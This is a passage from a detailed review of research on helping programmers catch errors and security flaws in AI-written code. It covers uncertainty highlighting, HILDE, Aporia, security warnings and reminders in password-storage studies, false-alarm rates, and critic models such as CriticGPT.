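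Later training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The average token probability in its wrong programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and its confidence was no more useful for telling right programs from wrong ones.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports somewhat better results from scoring each program by its five most uncertain tokens. This score ranked a correct program above an incorrect one about 73% of the time with Qwen3-14B, but only 67% and 59% of the time with two other models. Uncertainty in the comments alone did worse than guessing, at 38%. This matters for highlighting because one of the generation-probability highlights in the 30-programmer experiment fell on a comment.

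The same paper's full method combines token uncertainty, agreement between several plans for the program, and the share of model-written tests that the code passes. On one benchmark, removing the tests lowered the method's accuracy at ranking programs by 13 percentage points, while removing token uncertainty lowered it by 0.2 points. Running the code, even against tests that might be wrong, improved the ranking far more than token uncertainty did.

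### Highlighting after a failed test

Highlights may be more useful once the programmer already knows that the code is wrong. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) trained classifiers on *hidden states*, the internal numbers a model uses to calculate its token probabilities. When given only incorrect programs, the best classifier ranked a faulty line among its top three for 81% of programs by Qwen3-Coder and 71% of those by GPT-OSS-20B. Choosing lines at random would have scored 59% and 38%, which is high because many of the programs were short or had several faulty lines.

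When correct programs were included, the classifiers still tended to rank faulty lines above correct ones, but no threshold separated the two well. Klassert therefore suggests identifying programs that are probably wrong before pointing to lines in them. Participants in the 30-programmer experiment could similarly run tests before deciding where to look. Klassert also found that a classifier using only high-entropy tokens did worse than one using low-entropy tokens, and suggests that many uncertain tokens reflect "ambiguous but harmless decisions."

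Tools based on generation probability continue to appear. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) colors each token by its probability, plots its entropy and lets the user replace it with another candidate to see how the code would have continued. It can also average these numbers over a line, a statement or a whole block, which is closer to what some participants in the 2023 interviews wanted. Esmaeili says it helps practitioners find fragile parts of generated code, but reports no test with users. TokenScope also needs access to the model's probabilities and internal attention weights, which many commercial models don't provide. The resampling method that Gros and Devanbu tested needs neither and located errors better than generation probability did, but they did not try it with programmers.

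## Highlighting important choices and offering alternatives

Highlights based on generation probability don't show where the choice of token matters. For example, a model can assign a very high probability to a common but insecure function because that function appears often in its training data.

*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) studied 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. Many of the programs worked but had security flaws. A model was more uncertain about an insecure program it wrote than a secure one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One program passed a user's text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The flaw was on line 12, but the model was most uncertain at a list of forbidden words on line 5. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) found that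 overconfidence was common in the three models it tested.

### How HILDE decides what to highlight

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, built a coding assistant that tries to highlight important choices and offers alternatives at each one. It uses two models and works as follows:

1. A code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes a suggestion. For each token, HILDE records the most likely alternatives and their probabilities.
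2. The code model continues each alternative to the end of the line, which gives a preview of the code it would lead to.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, compares each preview with the original. It explains the difference, labels the change "significant", "minor" or "incorrect", and rates its importance from 0 to 1.
4. HILDE adjusts each token's entropy using these ratings and highlights the tokens that still score high.
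5. The programmer can open a highlighted token, read the alternatives and choose one.
6. The code model rewrites everything after that choice. HILDE generates ten versions and keeps the one most similar to the original code.

The adjustment in step 4 changes the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to the importance score. The paper gives no formula, but a simple version would multiply each alternative's probability by ten times the score, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. This is how it would work with made-up numbers:

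| | Naming a variable | Choosing a hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Original token | `total` (40%) | `sha256` (94%) |
| Alternatives | `result` (35%), `amount` (25%) | `scrypt` (3%), `pbkdf2_hmac` (3%) |
| Entropy | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Importance score | 0 | 0.9 |
| Original token after adjustment | 100% | 64% |
| Adjusted entropy | 0 | 0.91 |

Ordinary entropy would highlight the variable name, while the adjusted score highlights the hash function.

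The method depends on the small model's ratings, and Anaya González and colleagues don't report how accurate these were. It can also use only alternatives that are among the code model's likely continuations. Rahman and colleagues note that these rarely include one of the safest ways to store a password, the function bcrypt with a random salt. In Python, bcrypt comes from a separate library, so once the model has written `hashlib.`, the standard library for hashing, no valid next token can lead to bcrypt.

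### Choosing how to store a password

Anaya González and colleagues illustrate the tool with a fictional student who is writing a function to register users on a website. The suggested code runs each password through SHA-256 before storing it. SHA-256 is a *hash function*, which turns text into a fixed-length string that is impractical to reverse. A thief who steals the database can't read the passwords directly, but can hash guesses and look for matches, which is quick because SHA-256 is fast.

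The student opens the highlight on `sha256` and sees four alternatives:

| Alternative | HILDE's explanation, in brief |
|---|---|
| `md5` | Less secure |
| `pbkdf2_hmac` | Stronger password hashing |
| `hash` | Incorrect, because the function doesn't exist |
| `scrypt` | Needs a lot of memory, which makes mass guessing harder |

The explanations are important here because one alternative is worse than the original and another wouldn't run. The student picks `scrypt`, but the new line uses the same fixed text as the *salt* for every user. A salt is extra text that the program combines with a password before hashing. It should be random and different for each user, so that a thief has to attack each account separately. A second highlight leads the student to replace the fixed text with random bytes. The program then also has to store the salt to check the password at the next login.

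Live values or ordinary tests would probably not have exposed the original problem, because the SHA-256 version registers users correctly and its output looks as random as that of `scrypt`.

### Eighteen programmers and four risky tasks

The experiment had 18 participants, 16 of them students. On average, they rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5. Each participant did two tasks with HILDE and two with a control assistant, and had up to 15 minutes per task. The control assistant used the same code model as HILDE and offered up to five complete suggestions, but no highlights or explanations.

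The researchers chose tasks that were likely to make the model write vulnerable code. One Python task was to store a password and a cryptographic key, and the other was to open a file only if it was in a permitted folder. One C task was to write random numbers to a file, and the other was to read a person's name into memory. The researchers didn't mention security in the instructions, but asked participants to submit code they would be comfortable adding to a public project.

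| | HILDE | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Deliberate security repairs | 30 | 12 | not reported |
| Mean time before accepting a suggestion | 76 s | 36 s | < 0.001 |
| Mean time per task | 515 s | 396 s | 0.053 |
| Confidence in the solution (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The vulnerability averages are probably per participant, which would mean 48 vulnerabilities in total with HILDE and 70 with the control assistant. Participants produced working code in 70 of 72 attempts, so basic functionality hardly varied.

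The researchers used session logs to separate deliberate repairs from cases where the model happened to write secure code. Participants made 42 deliberate repairs, 30 of them (71%) with HILDE and 12 without it. Those 18 extra repairs are close to the difference of 22 vulnerabilities, so most of the improvement probably came from participants' own choices. The paper calls the difference in repairs significant but reports no test of it. A simple calculation gives p of about 0.01, but it assumes the repairs are independent, and several could have come from the same person.

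Every password solution written with the control assistant used insecure hashing. The assistant suggested only SHA-256 without a salt, so looking through its suggestions didn't help. Five participants also took repetition as a sign of quality when they used the control assistant. One assumed that a repeated pattern was "standard procedure".

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) had reported the same habit among 20 programmers using Copilot. One participant accepted an unfamiliar function call because every suggestion used it. Some participants also assumed the first suggestion was the best, and one wanted the tool to highlight the differences between suggestions.

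Agreement between a model's samples is poor evidence that code is secure. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 86% of the insecure working programs came from sets in which every other working program was also insecure. Gros and Devanbu found that agreement was fairly useful for locating ordinary errors, but a pattern that a model learned from insecure code will appear in most of its samples.

### Is the extra time a cost?

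With HILDE, participants spent about 41 seconds longer on a suggestion before accepting it and about two minutes longer on each task. The evidence for the difference in task time is uncertain because, judging from the published numbers, the p-value seems to come from a test that treats each of the 72 attempts as if a different person had made it.

An aid that makes people check code they would otherwise have accepted will inevitably take them some extra time. Participants in the control condition were faster partly because they accepted insecure code, much as accepting a faulty suggestion saved time in LEAP's Bigram task. The extra time here came with more repairs and fewer vulnerabilities, although Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study showed that more time doesn't always mean better checking.

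Participants probably spent some of the time waiting. In a later version of the paper, Anaya González and colleagues report that HILDE takes about ten times as long to respond as an ordinary assistant, because one suggestion can require hundreds of calls to the models. The time before accepting is counted from when the suggestion arrives, so it excludes the first wait, but it may include waits for rewritten code after a participant makes a choice. The time per task includes all the delays. They don't separate waiting from reading, so we don't know how much time a faster version would save.

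Three participants sometimes found HILDE's highlights and alternatives overwhelming, and one of them said irrelevant options got in the way of their own thinking. When participants chose an alternative, the model rewrote the code that followed, which could undo choices they had already made there. Most participants made those choices again, but some left the rewritten code as it was. Even so, NASA-TLX ratings showed no significant difference in workload.

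Over two tasks, participants spent about four extra minutes with HILDE and left 1.22 fewer vulnerabilities, or roughly 3.2 minutes for each vulnerability avoided. That seems worthwhile for code that handles passwords, but it would be less so for ordinary code or safer models. Rahman and colleagues found that 24–60% of working programs from open-weight models failed security tests, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If vulnerabilities were five times rarer and HILDE took just as much extra time, avoiding each one would take about 16 minutes.

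Other studies also suggest that speed alone is a poor measure of an assistant. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which inspired HILDE's experiment, found that participants who trusted the AI less and worked more on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, and these participants may already have known more about security. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that writes code for its users with a chatbot that leaves them to write it themselves. People were more productive with the agent but understood their code less well.

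Participants in the HILDE study were about equally confident with both assistants. The paper also states that they trusted AI-generated code more with HILDE, but its averages show the opposite (3.39 with HILDE and 3.72 with the control assistant, p = 0.02). Either the sentence or the numbers must be wrong, so this result can't support a conclusion about trust.

### A repair that was still unsafe

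In the file task, the program had to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. Checking that the path starts with `/safedir` isn't enough, because `/safedir/../secret` passes that check but leads outside the folder. Participants using HILDE often replaced this check with one based on `os.path.abspath`, which resolves the `..` in a path.

Using `abspath` still leaves a flaw involving *symbolic links*, which are files that point to another location. If `/safedir/notes` is a link to a secret file elsewhere, `abspath` returns `/safedir/notes` and the program opens the secret file. The function `os.path.realpath` follows the link and returns the real location, but nobody using HILDE chose it. One participant using the control assistant fixed the whole problem after reading outside documentation.

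The paper doesn't report whether HILDE ever offered `realpath`. Participants may have had no safe option in the list, or they may have stopped looking once they found an option safer than the original. In either case, a list of alternatives can lead programmers to mistake a partial fix for a complete one.

Rahman and colleagues' tool, SPLASH, finds important lines without relying on the writing model's alternatives. It gives the finished program to a reviewing model twice, once with instructions to review its security and once to review its style. For each token, it calculates

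*d* = log *p*(style) − log *p*(security)

where *p* is the probability that the reviewing model would reproduce the token under each instruction. A high value means that the token looks acceptable to a style reviewer but not to a security reviewer. In the `eval` example, the token after `eval` had a probability of 51% in the style review and less than 1% in the security review, so *d* was more than 3.9. The security review favored code that would parse the user's text safely. If a safety check is missing, the high values fall on the line where the check should have come first.

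SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for random ranking. But the scores only compare lines or programs written for the same task, so the top-ranked line in a secure program may be harmless. The evaluation also didn't test whether the ranking helps programmers.

### Which part of the aid helped

HILDE's participants received highlights, alternatives and explanations together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The highlights alone were probably not enough, since highlights based on generation probability showed no benefit in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment. However, HILDE's highlights were also better placed, which may matter as much as the alternatives and explanations.

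A few incidents suggest that alternatives need explanations. In the C task that asked for a name, participants could use `scanf`, which may write a long name past the end of the memory reserved for it, or `fgets`, which limits the length. One participant using HILDE noticed the highlight on `scanf`, read the explanation and switched to `fgets`. Another, using the control assistant, looked at alternatives, some of them secure, and vaguely remembered that `scanf` was unsafe, but accepted an insecure suggestion.

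Explanations can also do harm. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested highlights and written explanations separately in decisions about tutoring. Explanations increased over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions (p = 0.004), while highlights had no significant effect (p = 0.482). HILDE's explanations may be less risky because they compare several options instead of supporting one answer.

A simpler possibility is that HILDE reminded people to think about security. Anaya González and colleagues had slightly tuned the second model's prompt to find security-related choices, while the control assistant gave no hints about security. One participant said they didn't usually think about security, but that seeing the options motivated them to pick something safer. An explicit security warning might have had some of the same effect. Testing this would require a group that received the same security advice as plain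 text.

The control assistant may also have offered too little variety. The later version of the paper says the researchers set the code model's *temperature*, which controls how much its output varies, to 0. At that setting, a model normally gives almost the same answer every time. The paper doesn't explain how the control assistant still produced five different suggestions, and five participants complained that the suggestions were too similar. More varied suggestions from the control assistant might have narrowed the gap.

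### Asking about decisions before the agent writes code

An agent can write a whole feature at once, which leaves too many tokens to inspect one by one. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up to HILDE and shares three authors with it. Aporia asks the programmer about choices before an agent writes the code. For example, it might ask whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. It gives arguments for both answers, stores the programmer's decision in an editable list and generates tests for that decision, and then the agent writes the feature.

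Fourteen programmers each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at their program, participants described how it behaved, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open a paper's PDF.

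With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules participants described didn't match the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Each person had roughly half a mismatch on average with Aporia and one and a quarter with Claude Code. The paper's statistical model estimates that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia, while these percentages imply 61%. The model also appears to treat the rules as independent, although each person described about ten, so the reported p < 0.001 probably overstates the evidence.

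This result comes closer to measuring validation than a count of vulnerabilities does, because it shows whether people knew what the code did. Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and their reported workload didn't differ significantly. The study didn't compare how long the tasks took.

However, one participant admitted to clicking "yes" on some of Aporia's questions without thinking deeply, and most participants said they didn't always engage with the generated tests. Another participant said they would be fairly confident in the result because of the number of questions. That confidence is justified only if the questions cover the important choices, and Kasibatla and colleagues describe finding those choices as an open problem.

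## Warning that a suggestion may be insecure

HILDE needs two models and hundreds of calls to point out a risky choice. A simpler aid would just tell the programmer that a suggestion looks unsafe. A *security warning* is a message about one particular suggestion that points to a possible vulnerability in it. Researchers often test warnings alongside other interventions that leave the programmer with more or less to do:

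| Intervention | Example for code that stores passwords | What the programmer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Remember to store passwords securely" | Find the flaw, if there is one, and repair it |
| Guideline | A page of approved hash functions and settings | Compare the code with the page and repair it |
| Security warning | "This code uses MD5, which is unsafe for passwords" | Decide whether the warning is right and repair the code |
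| Automatic fix | Replacement code that uses bcrypt | Decide whether to accept the replacement |

Most of the aids described so far make checking easier. A warning instead raises the programmer's estimate of the chance that the suggestion is wrong (*q* in the inequality *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*). Someone who would have accepted the code at a glance now has a reason to look again, but they may still miss a flaw if they don't know what secure code looks like.

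### Why working code can be insecure

These two functions store and check passwords with MD5, an old and very fast hash function:

```python
def store(password):
    return hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

def check(password, stored):
    return store(password) == stored
```

A natural test would register a user with the password *tulip7*, then check that *tulip7* lets her in and *tulip8* doesn't. The code passes this test, as would a version that used bcrypt or one that saved passwords as readable text (*plaintext*). The test misses the flaw because it checks how the program behaves for its users, not what a thief could do with the stored data.

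Safer hash functions are deliberately slow. If a function repeats its calculation 10,000 times, each guess takes a thief 10,000 times as much work, and a search that would have taken an hour takes more than a year. Giving each of 1,000 users a different salt multiplies the work of trying a guess on everyone by another 1,000, and neither measure changes who can log in.

A programmer could expose part of the problem with a test that checks whether two users with the same password have different stored values. The MD5 code would fail because it has no salt. But only someone who already knew about salts would think of this test. Code that adds a random salt and then applies a single round of a fast hash would still pass.

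Other vulnerabilities are just as hard to see in a normal run. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that accept any certificate a server presents as proof of its identity. Such a program connects to the real server without trouble, but it would also connect to an impostor, who could then read the user's data.

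### What programmers do without a warning

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with an agent that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose to add a feature for updating user profiles, start a new project or debug a file upload. Each task raised a security problem, but the instructions didn't mention security.

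None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, though they had just discussed it in an interview. (A later passage in the paper gives the number as 12.) Two caught a problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the profile code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending a different ID. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer covered a type of attack that participant hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

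Two out of 14 is a rough baseline. The sample is small, and one participant who was happy with the result said he wouldn't have been happy with it in his actual job. But the interview should have made people more alert to security than usual, so the baseline could also be too high.

Developers don't necessarily change this behavior when they know that security counts. Mousavi and colleagues told 44 professional developers that their Java code would be evaluated for correctness and security. Each developer did one task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code, but it did not significantly improve security or lead to fully secure solutions. Only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, and many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure.

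Developers who have seen insecure suggestions may still not check new ones for security. In a survey reported in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1% of developers had noticed security issues in an assistant's suggested edits, but only 12.3% explicitly verified that suggestions were secure. 32.0% said they skimmed suggestions or rarely scrutinized them.

Experiments with older assistants found similar overconfidence. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an assistant based on Codex wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, 2023) studied 30 professionals who received insecure suggestions. People whose tool generated whole pieces of code were more likely to include insecure code than people who used a completion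 tool or no tool.

Assistants did less harm to security in two experiments that Mousavi and colleagues review. Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10% in one, and Copilot improved security in the other, but only on the more complex of two tasks.

### Warning people about MD5

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested whether an alert helps when the assistant's advice is wrong. In the study, 76 freelance developers wrote code to store passwords, each in one of four conditions. In three conditions, they used a ChatGPT-like assistant that suggested an insecure MD5 solution. The interventions were a prompt to consider security, a warning about insecure AI suggestions, and password-storage guidelines from OWASP (a software security nonprofit) and NIST (the US standards agency).

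All three kinds of intervention made participants more aware of security. But 32% of those notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak solution, which counts as over-reliance here. They mistakenly thought the solution was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

The 32% failure rate doesn't measure how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many people would have accepted the same suggestion without it. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary of the experiment, security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. The failure rate is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal, each had 19 people, so 32% would be six people, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 57%.

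Some programmers may accept MD5 despite a warning because they already believe it is safe. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) quotes one participant as saying that "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure." Others in that study thought secure storage meant making users choose longer passwords, or saw no need for hashing because the connection to the website was encrypted. A short warning contradicts what these people believe but gives them no way to tell which is right.

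The assistant's suggestion was always insecure, so the experiment can't show how often warnings would make people throw away secure code. Tang and colleagues' study of faulty Copilot code has the same limitation.

### What one sentence about security changed

The same research group then tested general reminders. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) hired 80 freelance developers to finish the registration feature of a university social network in Java, and randomly assigned 20 to each of four conditions. One group received only the task, a second was also told to use an AI tool of their choice, a third was also told "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely," and a fourth received both instructions. The AI tools were ordinary ones, mostly ChatGPT, in the versions available in the first half of 2024.

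The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, with one point each for hashing the password, adding a salt, generating the salt randomly, making the salt long enough, making the hash long enough, repeating the calculation often enough, and using a hash function that needs a lot of memory. They treated a score of 6, which a standard use of bcrypt achieves, as the industry standard. Some weak solutions could still score fairly high. A single round of SHA-256 with a random salt could score 5, although it lets attackers guess passwords quickly. MD5 without a salt scored 1.

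Anyone whose submission stored the password in plaintext, or in a form as easy to read, then received a message asking them to store it securely and resubmit. The counts in the third column come from the paper's list of submissions.

| Instruction at the start | Mean score, first submission | Plaintext at first | Mean score, final submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 of 19 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 17 of 19 | 3.4 |
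| Store the password securely | 4.0 | 3 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 of 20 | 3.9 |

Two groups have only 19 submissions each because two people never got their code to work. All 78 submitted programs worked, but 41 of them at first stored passwords in a form that anyone with access to the database could read.

The sentence about security made a large difference to scores on the first submission. They were significantly higher than with no instruction, both when the sentence appeared alone (p = 0.006) and when it came with the instruction to use AI (p = 0.048), after correction for six comparisons. Participants told to use AI without any mention of security scored lowest. This adds to the suspicion that HILDE reduced vulnerabilities partly by making people think about security.

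Participants didn't seem to realize how much they depended on the instruction. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored the password securely anyway. But in the two groups that didn't receive it, only 6 of 38 working programs hashed the password at first.

One possible reason this sentence worked, when a similar announcement did so little for Mousavi and colleagues' developers, is that password storage has a well-known answer that an assistant can supply in a few lines. In *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT five times to store a password securely, and four of the answers used bcrypt. The tasks in Mousavi and colleagues' study required getting several settings right. The sentence also specified what had to be secure, while the announcement covered the whole solution.

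The final scores are harder to compare because the researchers sent back only submissions that used plaintext. Eight people who had read the instruction from the start submitted weak, fast hashes such as SHA-256 or MD5 and were not asked to revise. People with no instruction ended up with the highest average, 5.2, but that doesn't establish that it is better to mention security once the code works. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to ask everyone to revise.

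The effect of AI is also unclear. In the group with both instructions, the 13 people who used AI scored significantly higher than the seven who didn't (p = 0.014). Six of those seven submitted plaintext. But all seven had been asked to use AI and chose not to, so they may have paid little attention to the other instructions too.

Yardim and colleagues also compare their results with an experiment run before AI assistants were common, in which freelancers scored an average of 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. They conclude that AI contributed to the higher scores in their own study. But among their participants who got no instructions, those who used AI did slightly worse on the first submission than those who didn't. The newer study also recruited from a different website, so other differences between the two groups of freelancers could explain the higher scores.

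### Between noticing a problem and repairing it

The message to people who had submitted plaintext resembled a warning, because only people with flawed code received it. It didn't name the flaw, though, so they had to find the repair themselves. The paper's list of submissions shows what they did:

| Outcome after the message | People |
|---|---|
| Reached the industry standard (6 points) | 19 |
| Came close (4–5 points) | 6 |
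| Used a weak hash (1–2 points) | 8 |
| Resubmitted a solution that still scored 0 | 2 |
| Did not resubmit | 6 |

Fewer than half of the 41 participants reached the industry standard, even though the message was accurate and they had time to act on it. Because 35 of them resubmitted, a study that measured only whether people responded would have reported a success rate of 85%.

Several of the six who didn't resubmit thought there was nothing to repair. Three were sure they had encrypted the password, but they had used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters. It turns *tulip7* into *dHVsaXA3*, which looks scrambled, but anyone can convert it back without a key. These participants needed an explanation of why their solution was unsafe, and the request for secure storage didn't include one.

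Other people know the right fix but can't get it to work. Yardim and colleagues also ran a laboratory study with 21 computer science students and recorded their screens. ChatGPT gave one student secure code that used bcrypt, but the student had trouble importing the library, told ChatGPT that they couldn't add libraries, and asked for another way to hash a password. ChatGPT then suggested SHA-256 without a salt, and the student scored 2. Another student asked for a version in plain Java to avoid an external library and got SHA-256 with a salt.

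Programmers can also overlook security advice when it appears among other suggestions. One student in the laboratory study asked ChatGPT about password validation, and the answer mentioned bcrypt between suggestions about how to make the feature work. The student used every suggestion except that one. In the interview, they said they hadn't been aware of security, but would have stored the password securely if the task had been at a company.

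A useful warning would therefore name the flaw, briefly explain what an attacker could do, and offer a repair that works in the current project. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) reaches conclusions that fit this, based on 97 publications, mainly about communicating with ordinary computer users. It recommends advice that people can act on, and notes that users want technical detail before they believe a message but struggle with the jargon. Programmers may cope better with jargon, but about half of the freelancers in Yardim and colleagues' study had misconceptions about password storage, despite rating their knowledge of it at 5.3 out of 7 on average.

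An automatic fix is another suggestion that the programmer has to validate. Supplying one therefore raises the same problem as HILDE's file task, where people accepted a safer option that was still unsafe.

### False alarms

A warning is worth reading only if it is right often enough. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a file containing a single harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log. The models in the study reported several possible types of vulnerability in it. The researchers also found that conventional scanners were easy to run, but that the many warnings were much harder to interpret, each of which they had to check in context.

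The share of warnings that are right depends on how common insecure suggestions are:

share of warnings that are right = *s* × *q* / (*s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*))

Even if a tool's detection rates stay the same, a smaller share of its warnings will be correct when fewer suggestions are insecure. Suppose a tool catches 80% of insecure suggestions and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones. If 40% of suggestions are insecure, 84% of its warnings are correct. If 6% are insecure, the rate that Rahman and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5, only 34% are correct.

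Better models therefore make the same warning system less useful. To keep 84% of warnings correct when 6% of suggestions are insecure, the tool would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of secure suggestions. Rahman and colleagues also chose tasks with security risks, so insecure suggestions are probably rarer in ordinary programming.

Neither password experiment measured the harm from false alarms, because all the warnings were about flawed code. Measuring it would require attaching some warnings to secure code and counting how many people rejected or needlessly rewrote that code.

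A tool that gives few false alarms may miss more real flaws, and programmers may assume that code without a warning is secure. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) tested ChatGPT on 100 programming questions about encryption. When an answer still contained a security violation, the researchers asked ChatGPT directly about the line responsible. Answers to 32 questions remained problematic, mostly because ChatGPT treated the encryption mode CBC as secure and gave no warning when the code used it unsafely. The study used an older model, but any tool that misses flaws creates the same danger as the unmarked code in the highlighting experiment.

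### Seeing the same warning every day

People can also stop responding to a message because they have seen it so often, which is called *habituation*. This can happen even if the warnings are right, though false alarms presumably speed it up. The password experiments can't show how quickly it happens, because each participant did only one task. The results are best read as the effect of a warning or reminder that is still new.

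The experiments described earlier offer only hints of habituation. One participant tuned out the generation-probability highlights, and an Aporia user clicked through some questions, but neither was responding to a security warning. To measure habituation directly, researchers would have to follow programmers for weeks and compare their reactions to early and later warnings.

A more basic problem with agents is that the programmer may not see the warning at all. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers in 2026 let agents run commands and edit files with automatic acceptance. A warning shown beside the code would then appear after the agent had already used the code. The tool could stop the agent until someone responds, but frequent interruptions would give people a reason to turn the warnings off.

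### Scanners, and instructions to the assistant

Many organizations already get warnings from *static analysis* tools, which search code for known problems without running it. Bappy and colleagues cite earlier research finding that developers avoid these tools because they misread the warnings, can't tell how serious a problem is, or find the tools awkward to fit into their work. A language model might help with the first two problems. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) presents case studies in which models explained a scanner's warnings and suggested reasonable repairs. The researchers planned to test the explanations on undergraduate programmers but had not yet done so, and the case studies can't show whether programmers would make better decisions.

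Another approach is to give the security advice to the assistant as standing instructions, so that it writes fewer insecure suggestions. A guide from OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security organization, recommends keeping these instructions short and specific. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two coding agents generated 400 web applications, and a fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced the number of reported security problems by about a third.

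This takes little effort, and it doesn't rely on a programmer noticing anything. But it leaves about two-thirds of the reported problems for someone to catch. Asking for security features also led the agents to install more outside packages, which can have vulnerabilities that a programmer would not find even by reading every line of the generated code.

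## Review comments written by a second model

Unlike a security warning, a *review comment* can be about any kind of flaw. A second model reads the code, usually together with the request it should satisfy, and lists suspected errors. A person then accepts or dismisses each one. For the faulty Bigram function, a useful comment would point out that the code doesn't break ties alphabetically.

Unlike a review comment, an explanation describes what the code does ("this loop keeps the pair with the highest count") without suggesting that anything is wrong. A fixed-rule warning appears whenever code matches a known pattern, such as a call to MD5. No such pattern would cover a rule about ties that only this request contains. The output of real review tools doesn't always fit the definition of a review comment. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) asked users what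 was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews. Four said the review sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it was factually wrong.

The programmer now has to judge the comment as well as the code. Suppose the second model also comments that `range(len(s) - 1)` skips the last pair and should be `range(len(s))`. The original line is right, although the comment describes what sounds like a common mistake. With the suggested change, the loop would count the last letter on its own as a pair, and the function would return *b* for *ab*. The programmer can break working code by accepting a wrong comment, or leave an error in place by dismissing a right one. They also still have to find any errors that no comment mentions.

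### A critic trained on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for use in training. Most of the critic's training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
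2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the code, knowing which bug they should mention.
4. A *reward model* learns to predict these rankings, and the critic learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Planting the bugs gave contractors something definite to judge the critiques against. With unmodified code, they agreed less about which critique was best.

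When the finished critic reviews a piece of code, it generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticized

A higher *k* favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off but did not know which balance was best.

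Contractors working alone caught far fewer planted bugs than the critic did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers also gave contractors the critic's comments as a draft to edit. On real ChatGPT errors, these contractors wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than the critic's own. They included more invented bugs and trivial complaints than contractors working alone, but fewer than the critic. People therefore contributed mainly by deleting the critic's bad comments, and less often by adding their own.

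These results come from other contractors' ratings of the critiques. All the code in the comparison had a known bug, so the experiment doesn't show how often a critic would lead people to reject correct code.

Another test was more like deciding whether to accept a suggestion, though most of its answers were not code. Contractors read the critic's reports of problems in answers that one contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic claimed to have found a problem. Reading a critique may also make people rate more harshly.

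A comment can also correctly identify a flaw but recommend an inadequate repair. McAleese and colleagues give an example from the `/safedir` task that HILDE's participants later did. CriticGPT correctly commented that checking the start of the path is unsafe because of symbolic links and folders with similar names, such as `/safedir2`. It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which handles the similar names but not the links, unless the program also calls `realpath`.

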